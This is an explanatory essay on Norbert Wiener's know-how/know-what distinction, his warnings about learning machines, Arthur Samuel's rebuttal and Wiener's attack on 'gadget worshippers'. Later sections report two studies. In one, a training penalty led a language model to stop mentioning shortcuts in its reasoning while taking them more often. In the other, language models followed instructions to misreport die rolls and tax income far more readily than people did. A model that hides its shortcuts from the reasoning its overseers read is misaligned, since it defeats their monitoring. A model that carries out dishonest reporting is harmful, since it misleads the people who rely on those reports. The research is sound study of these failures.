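# Norbert Wiener on know-how, know-what and the gadget worshippers

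## Know-how and know-what in The Human Use of Human Beings, 1950 and 1954

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. From the late 1940s he also wrote for the general public about the social effects of automatic machines. He complained that the United States had a great deal of know-how, the ability to accomplish a given purpose, but very little of what he called know-what, the judgment by which we decide what our purposes are to be. In his last book, published in 1964, he criticised the "gadget worshippers", engineers and organisers who prize machines for lacking human limits and shift responsibility onto them.

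During the Second World War, Wiener worked on anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes some seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener developed a statistical theory for predicting that position from the aircraft's path so far. With the engineer Julian Bigelow, he designed a radar-guided control system for the guns, which never saw combat, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). The work drew him to feedback, which means correcting an action while it is under way by comparing its results with its goal. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth connected feedback in engineering with similar loops in the human nervous system, according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* followed in 1948.

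The New York Review of Books traces Wiener's decision to have nothing more to do with government or industry to the atomic bombings of 1945. A researcher working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his refusal as an open letter in January 1947. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear, Wiener (1947) wrote, that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He knew that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere, but someone who asks for a technique is also asking for help with its purpose, and Wiener wanted a say in that purpose.

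In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) presented cybernetics to general readers without the mathematics. He revised the book in 1954. The passage on know-what that later writers quote is in chapter X of the revised edition, and the quotations from it use that edition's wording.

### The chess player and the governing machine

Chapter X begins with devices that help people, such as a glove for the deaf and an artificial lung. Wiener then turns to machines with "very sinister possibilities", and his example is the automatic chess player. He had sketched one that would work out every line of play two moves ahead and choose the one that left it best placed by some simple method of scoring. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, had improved on the scheme and suggested that it might be a first step towards a machine for evaluating military situations and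 picking the best move. Wiener took this suggestion seriously. The theory of games, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematics of strategy, had made a deep impression in Washington.

He then spends several pages quoting Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather information on matters such as production and the market, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. Human affairs allow only probable forecasts, but the anti-aircraft predictor already worked with probabilities, so Dubarle thought this would complicate the machine without making it impossible. He likened government to a game with a very large number of players and an incomplete set of rules. A state that owned such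 a machine would be the best-informed player at every level, and could offer everyone else the choice of immediate ruin or planned co-operation without using outside violence.

Dubarle did not expect this soon. The quantity of data was one obstacle, but a harder one was that people react to the results of the game and so change its rules while it is going on. He saw the failure of the Gallup Poll in the 1948 American election as an example. He could see only two conditions under which prediction would become stable. Either a skilled player exploits the ignorance of the mass of players, or the players have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few. Both led him to fear a world state beside which Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, "was nothing but a pleasant joke". He advised the teams creating cybernetics to take on some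 serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

Wiener thought the governing machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that one person, or a block of people, would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders could do this without machines, by using techniques so indifferent to human possibility that an engineer might as well have designed them. He thought something of the kind was already in operation on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of "a machine-like group of men" who made policy by the theory of games.

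Wiener's reassurance about the machine itself applies only to the present. Its great weakness, he says, is that it "cannot yet" take account of the vast range of probability in human affairs, and this weakness has saved us "so far". He offers no reason to think the weakness will last. He also agrees with Dubarle that anthropologists and philosophers are needed. Scientists, he says, have to know what human nature is and what purposes are built into it, even when they use the knowledge as soldiers or statesmen, and they have to know why they wish to control people. A page later he calls what he finds lacking "know-what".

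### The engineer and his piano

Wiener writes that American newspapers have boasted of the country's know-how since the discovery of the atomic bomb, which he calls a "misfortune". He considers know-what more important and says the United States does not have too much of it. People use know-what to decide "not only how to accomplish our purposes, but what our purposes are to be".

To show the difference, Wiener tells a story about a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, a piano that plays itself. Within a week or two it became clear that the engineer was fascinated by the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music. He valued the piano because it let some inventor show off his skill at overcoming certain difficulties in producing music. Wiener calls this attitude estimable in a second-year high-school student, and leaves the reader to decide how estimable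 it is in a man on whom the country's cultural future depends.

Wiener complains that the engineer has, without noticing, put the ingenuity of the device in place of what it is for. Admiring a mechanism is still a purpose, and the engineer does no harm. He misses some music by treating a piano this way, but Wiener has just mentioned the atomic bomb and leaves the reader to compare the two.

### The tragic view of life

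Wiener turns from the piano to fairy tales. Children learn from them that a djinnee in a bottle should be left there, that the fisherman who asks heaven for too many favours for his wife ends up where he began, and that anyone given three wishes should be very careful what they wish for. He sees these lessons as a childish version of the tragic view of life, which the Greeks held and many modern Europeans still hold, but which he says is "somehow missing in this land of plenty".

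Wiener's tragic view is that the world is huge and mostly hostile, not a "pleasant little nest", and that people achieve great things in it only by defying the gods, who punish them for it. His model of the scientist is Prometheus, who stole fire for mankind and was chained for it. The gods punish the ignorant as well as the arrogant. Someone who held this view would approach the splitting of the atom "with fear and trembling", and would not calmly hand a machine the responsibility for choosing between good and evil.

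Wiener's fear of know-how without know-what depends on the belief that some mistakes cannot be corrected. If every mistake could be, a country could get by on know-how, trying things and fixing what went wrong. In 1954, two years after the first test of a hydrogen bomb, it was not hard to believe that some mistakes were irreversible.

Wiener then charges that the modern American will accept "the superior dexterity of the machine-made decisions" without much inquiry into the motives and principles behind them. This reads better as a prediction than as a description of what Americans were already doing, because his evidence is thin. He offers some newspaper boasting, one engineer and a generalisation about national character, and names no case in which Americans had let a machine decide something important.

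### The paw and the bottle

Two old stories show what happens to people who accept decisions in this way. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), an old soldier brings home from India a dried paw that can grant three wishes. A father wishes for money to finish paying for his house. The next day a man from the factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the firm will pay exactly that sum as compensation. The mother makes the father wish their son alive again. When something knocks at the door in the night, the father uses the last wish to send it away. Wiener tells only the first wish, apparently from memory, since he gives the sum as a hundred pounds instead of Jacobs's two hundred.

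The other story is *The Fisherman and the Jinni*, from the *Thousand and One Nights*. A fisherman nets a jar closed with the seal of Solomon and opens it. The jinni inside had planned to enrich whoever freed him, but after centuries of waiting he swore to kill his rescuer instead. The fisherman says he doubts that so large a creature could fit in the jar. When the jinni climbs back in to prove it, the fisherman shuts the lid.

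Wiener matches each story to a kind of decision machine. One that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded". Like the paw, it grants what someone asked for, whether or not that was what he meant. Wiener would let such a machine decide our conduct only if we had first examined the laws of its action and knew fully that it would act on principles acceptable to us. A machine that learns, changing how it acts in light of past results, resembles the djinnee. It will "in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have decided, or even in a way that we could accept. Wiener warns that anyone who throws his responsibility onto either kind of machine casts it to the winds and will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind".

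The comparison between the djinnee and a learning machine is more apt than Wiener points out, because in the tale the years in the jar turned the djinnee against his rescuer. Wiener also leaves out the fisherman's escape. His 1949 essay "The Machine Age", which *The New York Times* planned to print but never did, may explain why. In an excerpt later quoted by Vice, he wrote that every degree of independence given to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle. The 1954 wording is milder, dropping "defiance" and saying only that the machine has no obligation to agree with us.

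Earlier in the same chapter, Wiener says that a designer can give a learning machine preferences, which are statistical leanings that experience may alter, or constraints, which experience cannot change. If the rules of chess are only preferences, the machine may change "without notice" into one that does a totally different task, whereas if they are constraints, it can keep learning tactics and still play chess. Constraints might have helped with the djinnee, by fixing in advance what the machine may not do, but Wiener does not return to them there. Perhaps he thought that human conduct has no set of rules that could be built in.

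The monkey's paw and the player piano also illustrate different faults. The father in Jacobs's story wants something reasonable, to pay off his house, and would never have given up his son for it. His wish went wrong in how it was granted. The engineer got exactly what he wanted but, in Wiener's view, wanted the wrong thing. Wiener attributes both faults to a lack of know-what, yet a nation could correct one and keep the other. He could answer that knowing what you want includes knowing what you would refuse to give up for it, and that the father never asked himself that. This is a fair answer, but it makes know-what much more demanding than choosing good purposes.

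### Machines made of people

Near the end of the chapter, Wiener extends the word "machine" to organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" rather than in their full right as responsible human beings. It matters little, he argues, that the raw material is flesh and blood. Bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations can all be machines in this sense, and they too will fail to give us the right answers unless we ask the right questions. He writes that a Monkey's Paw "of skin and bone" is as deadly as one of steel, and that a corporation can play the part of the djinnee.

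In that sentence, an army or a company becomes a machine only when its members stop answering for what they do, so Wiener is not condemning organisation as such. The first edition helps to explain the thought. It attacks organisations in which all orders come from above "and none return", a remark his biographer Steve Heims quotes in the introduction to a 1989 reprint. In cybernetic terms, such an organisation has cut its own feedback. The people at the bottom may see that an order is producing something nobody intended, but they have no way to say so.

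The extension also fits his reply to Dubarle, where he already treated a group of men with a technique as a governing machine. But it raises doubt about how much of the warning concerns technology. If a ministry can follow instructions as literally as a computer, the danger predates computers, and Wiener does not explain in these pages what computers add to it.

### The two editions

The 1950 edition was angrier than the 1954 one. Heims quotes the first edition's stated aim, "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings", and contrasts it with the 1954 preface, whose theme is the influence of probability on modern science and life, by way of the physicist Willard Gibbs. The revision's biggest loss on the subject of know-what is the closing pages of 1950 (pages 228–9), which Heims reprints in an appendix. Wiener there describes freedom of opinion as crushed between the Church and the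 Communist Party, and says that the United States is developing a rigidity of its own, which borrows the methods of both without the faith of either. He calls the FBI, in its new role of political censor, a counterpart to the Soviet secret police, and speaks of a new inquisition of teachers' oaths and congressional committees. He then says that "the American worship of know-how as opposed to know-what" is once more hampering the country.

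In that sentence know-how means techniques of propaganda and policing, not engineering, copied from an opponent by leaders who will not refer their acts to any guiding principles. The 1954 edition drops these pages. It keeps a single jab, that Russia has had its Berias "and that we have our McCarthys", and the general charge in chapter X that the modern American has very little know-what. Someone who reads only the revised text finds the idea alongside a bomb, a piano and some decision machines, and can easily take it to be about engineers, though in 1950 it was at least as much about governments.

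The reason for the cuts is uncertain. Heims points to the politics of 1954, when the government humiliated the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as a security risk, and supposes that the publisher preferred a safer emphasis. Wiener was busy with other projects and took little interest in the revision, though he must have agreed to it. Mark Stahlman, a godson of Wiener, called the editions "practically different books" in *cybernetics and the Internet*, a mailing-list post he wrote as Newmedia (2006). He believed that Wiener rewrote the book because he had given up on warning anyone. Heims, who lists particular changes, found several chapters essentially the same. His account is safer to rely on, and a man who had given up on warning anyone would hardly have left the last pages of chapter X so fierce.

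Indirect evidence suggests that the player-piano story was probably in the 1950 text as well. In the closing pages, Wiener writes that it is "again" the worship of know-how that does the harm, so he must have raised the subject earlier in the book. Nielsen (2025), in *Strong Men and Strong Machines*, takes a slightly different wording of the story from the writer Nicholas Carr, with two sentences about the engineer's motives where the 1954 text has one. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about an America run by machines and managers. Morse, in *Sensational Implications*, cites the critic David Hughes for the view that Vonnegut drew on the 1950 edition, before Wiener "toned down" the book. An essay on the novel's title, Behavioral Scientist's *The Difference Between ‘Know-How’ and ‘Know-What’*, also connects it with know-how and know-what. It would be a large coincidence if Vonnegut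 had found his title elsewhere, though he could have, since player-pianos were common.

### Knowledge or choice?

The name "know-what" suggests a kind of knowledge, and part of the chapter supports this. When Wiener asks scientists to learn what purposes are built into human nature, he is asking for facts that an anthropologist might establish. But those facts would not be enough, because people have many built-in purposes, some of them ugly. A propagandist could use a list of them, and a government could not tell from the list which purposes to serve or whose to put first.

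Other sentences treat know-what as a choice. Wiener speaks of man's responsibility "for his choice of good and evil", and he ends the chapter by saying that we now face that choice. But know-what seems to be more than choosing. The engineer chose his piano freely and was happy with it, so by that measure he had as much know-what as anyone, yet Wiener plainly believes he chose badly. It also makes little sense to say that a whole country is short of choices.

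By know-what, Wiener seems to mean something between the two, a capacity for judging purposes that people can have to different degrees and exercise well or badly. Philosophers since Aristotle have called something like it practical wisdom. Judging purposes requires a standard, and Wiener gives his only in scattered phrases. He wants people treated as responsible human beings, and the 1950 edition closes with the hope of an America where man can become human "in the fullest and richest sense of the word". He does not argue for this standard, and the passage gives readers who rank national power or cheap goods above it no reason to change their minds.

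The distinction between know-how and know-what is also less clear than the slogan suggests. By Wiener's definition, know-what determines how we accomplish our purposes as well as what they are. The story of the monkey's paw shows why it must cover both, because nobody can judge a wish without some idea of how it will come true. Examining the laws of a machine's action, as Wiener demands, is work for an engineer. The remedy for too little know-what therefore includes a good deal of know-how. The man with the piano might have been good at this kind of know-how, since he at least wanted to see how the thing worked.

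Wiener gives hints about how to acquire know-what, but no method. He recommends the company of anthropologists and philosophers. He thinks well of fairy tales and Greek tragedy, and says that the only security in a dangerous world is the "somewhat negative one of humility and restrained ambitions". In the 1949 essay, as Vice quotes it, he says that only a humanity "capable of awe" will be able to control its new powers. All of this teaches caution, which would help a person see when not to use a new power, but it gives very little help with the other half of his definition of know-what, which was about what to want.

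## The 1960 article on learning machines and Arthur Samuel's reply

When Wiener revised his book in 1954, he could illustrate what a learning machine might do with a fairy tale, but not with a real machine. He wrote that the time was "not yet ripe" for a chess-playing machine that learned from its own games, though he expected one before long. By the end of the decade he had a real example in a checkers (draughts in Britain) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program improved with practice, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat Samuel.

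Wiener based a new argument on this program and presented it in a lecture at the American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can outdo their designers in some respects, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

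### How the checkers program learned

Samuel took up checkers for the publicity. Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, recalled that the University of Illinois had given $110,000 for a computer, which was far too little. He planned to have the computer beat the winner of a championship match in a neighbouring town, then ask the trustees for more money. Nearly two years later he had a program but still no computer, so he left for IBM. The company disliked its engineers spending time on checkers, and he added a learning feature partly to make the work look respectable. According to the obituary *Arthur Samuel*, nobody in the 1950s and 1960s did better work on making computers learn from experience.

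Wiener explains the method more fully in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* than in the article. The program gives each legal move a figure of merit, a score that depends on factors such as how many squares the player would command, how freely his pieces could move and how many pieces he would have. In the simplest version, the program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total.

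Between games, the machine reviews its record and scores the weights themselves by whether the positions they rated highly came up mostly in games it won or in games it lost. It then plays on with the weights that scored best.

Wiener suggests that the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 9:4:4 at one time and 10:3:2 at another. He does not show how this change would affect the choice of move, so the table applies both sets of weights to two moves, X and Y, using invented feature values.

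| Move | Command, mobility, pieces (invented) | Score at 9:4:4 | Score at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1, 0 | 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 | 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 |
| Y | 1, 3, 3 | 9 + 12 + 12 = 33 | 10 + 9 + 6 = 25 |

The program plays Y with the first weights, because Y does well on pieces. With the second weights it plays X, which gains no pieces but commands more of the board. Nobody programmed it to choose X, and the criterion of success, winning under the rules of checkers, stayed the same. An opponent who used to beat the program by offering it pieces as bait could no longer rely on that trick.

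Samuel's program used the same weights at every stage of the game, so it was clumsy at finishing off an opponent when few pieces were left. The 1960 article doesn't mention that Samuel was not an expert at checkers and began to beat his program again after a little more practice. Wiener added this in 1964 but thought it irrelevant, since the program had won for a time and had learned to win.

Wiener also argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's habits, he should have had no trouble defeating it. That does not follow, because an adding machine can beat its designer at sums without ever surprising him. The new weights are better evidence that Samuel could not foresee the program's habits, since he could know every line of the program and still not know which weights it would have by the end of the week.

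### What learning leaves fixed

In 1954 Wiener distinguished preferences, which experience can alter, from constraints, which it cannot. The distinction fits this program well, with the weights as preferences and the rules of checkers as constraints. If the rule against moving an ordinary piece backwards were only another weight, the review would reduce it, because games with illegal backward moves would be easier to win. Before long the program would be playing a different game from checkers and winning it, which is the drift Wiener had warned of in chess.

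People supply the criterion of success from outside, and everything the machine learns depends on it. The criterion is neither a preference nor a constraint on particular moves. It causes no difficulty in checkers, where even a child can tell who has won. Wiener's example of the other extreme is the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. No machine could learn to play that game, because winning has no meaning in it.

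War and business fall somewhere between the two. Wiener thought people could turn them into games with definite rules, but somebody would have to decide what counts as winning. If that person decided badly, a machine could follow every rule of a war game and still pursue the wrong kind of victory.

Wiener's most important case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. Such a machine could not train on real wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, as officers do. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

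In 1964 he added that such a machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory ruled that out. He also explained that the mistake would be hard to catch. War games have always lagged behind real wars, but in the past veterans could point this out. No one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so no one could check the rules of the game against experience.

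Wiener gave little evidence that anyone was planning this, saying only that he knew "nothing to contradict the assumption" that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea. But his argument does not depend on such plans, because the same gap can arise wherever people train a machine on a substitute for what they want.

### Speed and the off switch

Many people told Wiener that such fears were foolish, because nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and they can always step in and change its policy. He conceded that we may well be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build, sooner or later. But "later" may mean years or generations, and the machine may finish its task long before then, just as a driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall however good his brakes are.

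To control a machine, then, people need information as well as a way of stopping it. Wiener compares a paralysed man, who cannot move his muscles, with a man who has locomotor ataxia. The second man's muscles may be sound, but he falls over too because he cannot sense his body's position. The owner of a fast machine may be in a similar situation, with a working off switch but no idea that it is time to use it.

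Wiener's first example is Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a boy left alone with the housework enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the charm that stops it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look for the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. His second example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles that no one will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

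The apprentice is an odd example for a point about information, because he can see the water rising and knows the broom should stop. His trouble is closer to paralysis. The factory owner does lack information, but not because his machines are too fast, since six months is enough time to check the warehouse. He was relying on a machine that would report success as long as bottles came off the line. Wiener's argument is therefore broader than his emphasis on speed suggests, because people lose control whenever they cannot see, or do not look at, the results that matter to them.

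Wiener restates this correctly in *God and Golem, Inc.* He says that people usually get what they want by feedback, and that they can turn back in time because the feedback "goes through us". If engineers put the whole loop inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the machine will carry out a badly stated wish to the end. He would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

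### The slave and the purpose

Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. He wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have ended up directing his master, and he expected the same to happen with machines as they became more capable.

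The Greek seems to pose a different danger from the bottle factory, because he had purposes of his own, whereas the factory has none and does exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener gives no reason why greater intelligence should give a machine its own purposes. On a more modest reading, the two cases are connected because no order covers everything, so a useful servant has to fill in what his master left out. If he adds nothing, he will carry the order to absurd lengths, as the factory does. The more he adds, the more he relies on his own judgment, and the master controls the outcome only as far as their judgments agree.

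Wiener retells the story of the monkey's paw and draws from it the general rule that when two agencies quite foreign to each other work together without fully communicating their purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. In the sentence that later writers quote most often, he concludes that if we use a machine we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one "which we really desire", rather than a mere "colorful imitation of it".

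The sentence begins with an "if", and Wiener demands certainty about the purpose only when correction is impossible. Someone who can watch the machine work and stop it can give it a rough instruction, as people do with each other every day. Wiener gives no way of meeting his demand, and his own account of the war game suggests that sometimes nobody could meet it.

The article closes with the partnership between scientists and history, in which the human being is the faster partner because fifty years are to science as a day is to a person. A scientist who believes that his work serves human ends has to keep re-examining that belief, though he will see only a small part of the result. Wiener denies that we always do better by rushing to use new powers. This repeats his earlier complaint about know-how, though the article never mentions know-what.

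### What had changed since the first book

In the 1954 edition, Wiener dismissed the idea that Dubarle's governing machine might take control of humanity by itself. He also warned readers not to take too seriously the foresight of Samuel Butler, the English novelist whose *Erewhon* (1872) imagines machines conquering mankind, and called Butler's statements "rather incisive figures of speech than scientific remarks". By 1960 his view had changed considerably. He complained of people who had "pooh-poohed" the dangers and contradicted Butler, and wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer".

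In an unpublished 1949 essay, Wiener had already written about learning machines defying our wishes. He also made the point about literal-mindedness there, writing that machines will carry out our actual requests "and not what we ought to ask them to do", as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. The 1960 article added the example of a program that had beaten its author and an account of why people might fail to correct a machine in time.

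Wiener also continued to blame people. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might some day get the upper hand, he said there was "definitely" such a danger unless we took a realistic attitude. He attributed the danger to intellectual laziness.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who had written the program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage that begins "A machine is not a genie". Samuel wrote that a machine does not work by magic and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive also quotes the words "Wiener to the contrary", which the other extract omits.

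Samuel's main argument was that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

The second choice would not have troubled Wiener much. He had founded a science on the idea that animals and machines control themselves in similar ways, and a person can accept that without thinking the will is an illusion. But Samuel's argument does weaken the comparison with the slave. His program had no desire to control IBM, and if Wiener meant that a more intelligent version would develop one, he should have explained why.

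Samuel's argument does not answer the bottle factory example. The owner specified maximum productivity, and the machines derived everything else from that. By Samuel's account, the owner intended the unsold bottles, when he had intended only to make money. The phrase "as specified in advance" wrongly equates an intention with its specification. The two often differ, and then a program can follow its instructions exactly and defeat the purpose of the person who wrote them. Wiener's warning about purposes depends only on this possibility and requires neither magic nor a will in the machine.

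Samuel did not change his mind. In the 1983 talk, he recalled writing in 1962 that to make machines that seem smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". This seems inconsistent with his program having beaten him, unless he meant that he was better at programming than it was. He later commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener for an edition of Wiener's *Collected Works*. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) approved of the younger Wiener's view that the dangers of machines were "not those of an independent will and purpose" but of our own stupidities. He thought that Wiener had then developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that events had shown his fears to be "largely unjustified".

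In 1981 this was a reasonable claim about computers in general, but it was weaker as a verdict on learning machines because so few existed. Two years later Samuel complained that learning was still "not noticeable in AI systems", and that books on the subject devoted an embarrassing amount of space to his own work of twenty years before.

### A penalty that taught silence

Learning machines are now common, and engineers regularly see them satisfy a criterion in ways nobody wanted. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a recent case at Google. During a training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

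Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

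This was one small run, separate from the training of any model that Google released, and the 26% counts signs of shortcuts, which may not match the actual shortcuts exactly. Still, it is close to a direct test of what Samuel and Wiener disagreed about. Samuel's description holds at every step, because the training applied the rules people gave it and nothing in the result requires a will. But the engineers' intention still failed, because the penalty they meant to discourage shortcuts partly measured talk about shortcuts, and the training reduced that talk.

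The failure also made itself harder to notice. The engineers read a model's reasoning to find out how it reaches its answers, and after this training the reasoning was less informative. They could have stopped the run at any moment, but like Wiener's patient with ataxia, they were losing the feedback they needed to know when to act.

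## The attack on gadget worshippers, 1964

In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener shifted his attention from what machines might do to the people who were eager to have them do it. The book grew out of lectures he gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, an abbey near Paris. MIT Press published it in 1964, and it won a posthumous National Book Award, according to The Marginalian (2019). In Jewish legend, the golem is a clay man whom a rabbi of Prague brought to life with incantations. Wiener calls the machine the golem's modern counterpart, and the book is about the points where cybernetics touches on religion. The attack on gadget worshippers is in chapter V.

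### Sorcery and simony

Wiener asks why Christians condemned sorcery, and looks for the answer in the Black Mass. The sorcerer, he says, is nearer to orthodoxy than most of us realise, because he too believes that an ordained priest can turn bread into the body of Christ and that the consecrated bread can work further miracles. His sin is to use the bread for his own advantage. Simony, the buying and selling of church offices and their powers, is a related offence named after Simon Magus, who tried to bargain with Saint Peter for the power to work miracles. Wiener imagines Simon's bewilderment at learning that this power was not for sale, and says inventors who decline a flattering offer meet the same attitude in industrialists.

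Wiener thinks automatic machines seem supernatural to ordinary people, although they are not. He proposes to call it simony or sorcery when someone uses "the magic of modern automatization" for personal profit or to start a nuclear war. He does not object to building automata or studying their theory, which he defends as legitimate curiosity.

The comparison works only if a great power has a proper use. A believer knows what the consecrated bread is for, but Wiener does not say what automation is for, only that we have not yet got beyond good and evil. He also groups personal profit with nuclear war, although a factory owner who automates to cut his costs is after personal profit and may make shoes cheaper for everyone. Wiener perhaps meant people who care about nothing except profit, though he does not say so. The sorcerer does add something to the earlier fairy tales, because he understands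 his power well enough and wants it for a bad purpose, whereas the father with the monkey's paw made a decent wish that went wrong.

### A subordinate who never talks back

Wiener describes the gadget worshipper as a man who serves power and resents the limitations of mankind. Wiener knew the type best from his own country, with its slogans about free enterprise, but says it exists under communism too. The gadget worshipper dislikes having to work through people because he cannot depend on or predict them. You can recognize him by the subordinates he chooses, who are meek and industrious but generally ineffective once he stops directing them.

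The gadget worshipper is delighted to learn that a machine can take over some of his subordinates' work. It is faster and more accurate than they were, and it does the job while "never talking back". Wiener compares it to the slave of Aladdin's lamp, who needs no quarters and asks for neither a day off nor a television set. This slave will not give his master even "a questioning glance" if the master's plans are morally doubtful.

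That glance is useful because an assistant who hesitates over an order tells his employer something about it while there is still time to change it. In 1950 Wiener had complained of organisations in which orders come down and nothing goes back up, and the gadget worshipper sees this as an improvement. He also expects to own a slave who is both intelligent and completely obedient, which Wiener had called a contradiction in a 1960 article.

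Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and machines respond to a dishonest order. Their participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some wrote instructions for another person or a language model to report for them. In this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

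The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the researchers could make them less obedient. When they ended the user's message with a flat prohibition on misreporting, none of the models cheated most of the time in the die task. A manufacturer can therefore build a less obedient machine, but the gadget worshipper may not want one. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

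### Placing the responsibility elsewhere

Wiener suspected a further motive, which he admitted was "harder to establish in any concrete case". People facing a terrible decision want to place the responsibility on something else, such as chance, their superiors, or a device they do not fully understand but presume to be objective. Castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, defended himself by pointing to his orders. An army issues some blank cartridges to a firing squad so that each man can believe he did not kill the prisoner. Wiener was sure that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war will ease his conscience in the same way.

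Of Wiener's examples, only the official uses a machine, and that case is a prediction. The castaways are also a weak example, because drawing lots may be the fairest way to make a choice that none of them should make alone. The firing squad is a much better one. The blanks only change what the soldiers can believe about their own part in the execution, and a machine that works from vague instructions could do the same for its owner.

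Köbis and colleagues tested something close to this in another die-roll experiment. They randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them without a machine | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
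| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A participant who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a six when the die showed a one. With the dial, he could ask for profit and let the program misreport the rolls. The researchers repeated the experiment with 801 people who could choose to report for themselves. About half chose the machine, and the results for that half were almost the same.

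The 15% needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have scored about 14%. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers that participants reported, and their main findings held. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75%, which is harder to explain because the rule-writers could not rely on vague instructions.

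The machine itself may matter less than the vagueness. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary English, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people to in the die task. In the tax task, they asked machines only slightly more often. Delegating to people can have a similar effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who had money to share tended to pick the agents who would give the least away. Still, most people do not seem eager to delegate. After trying the task both ways, 74% of the participants in the English-language experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future.

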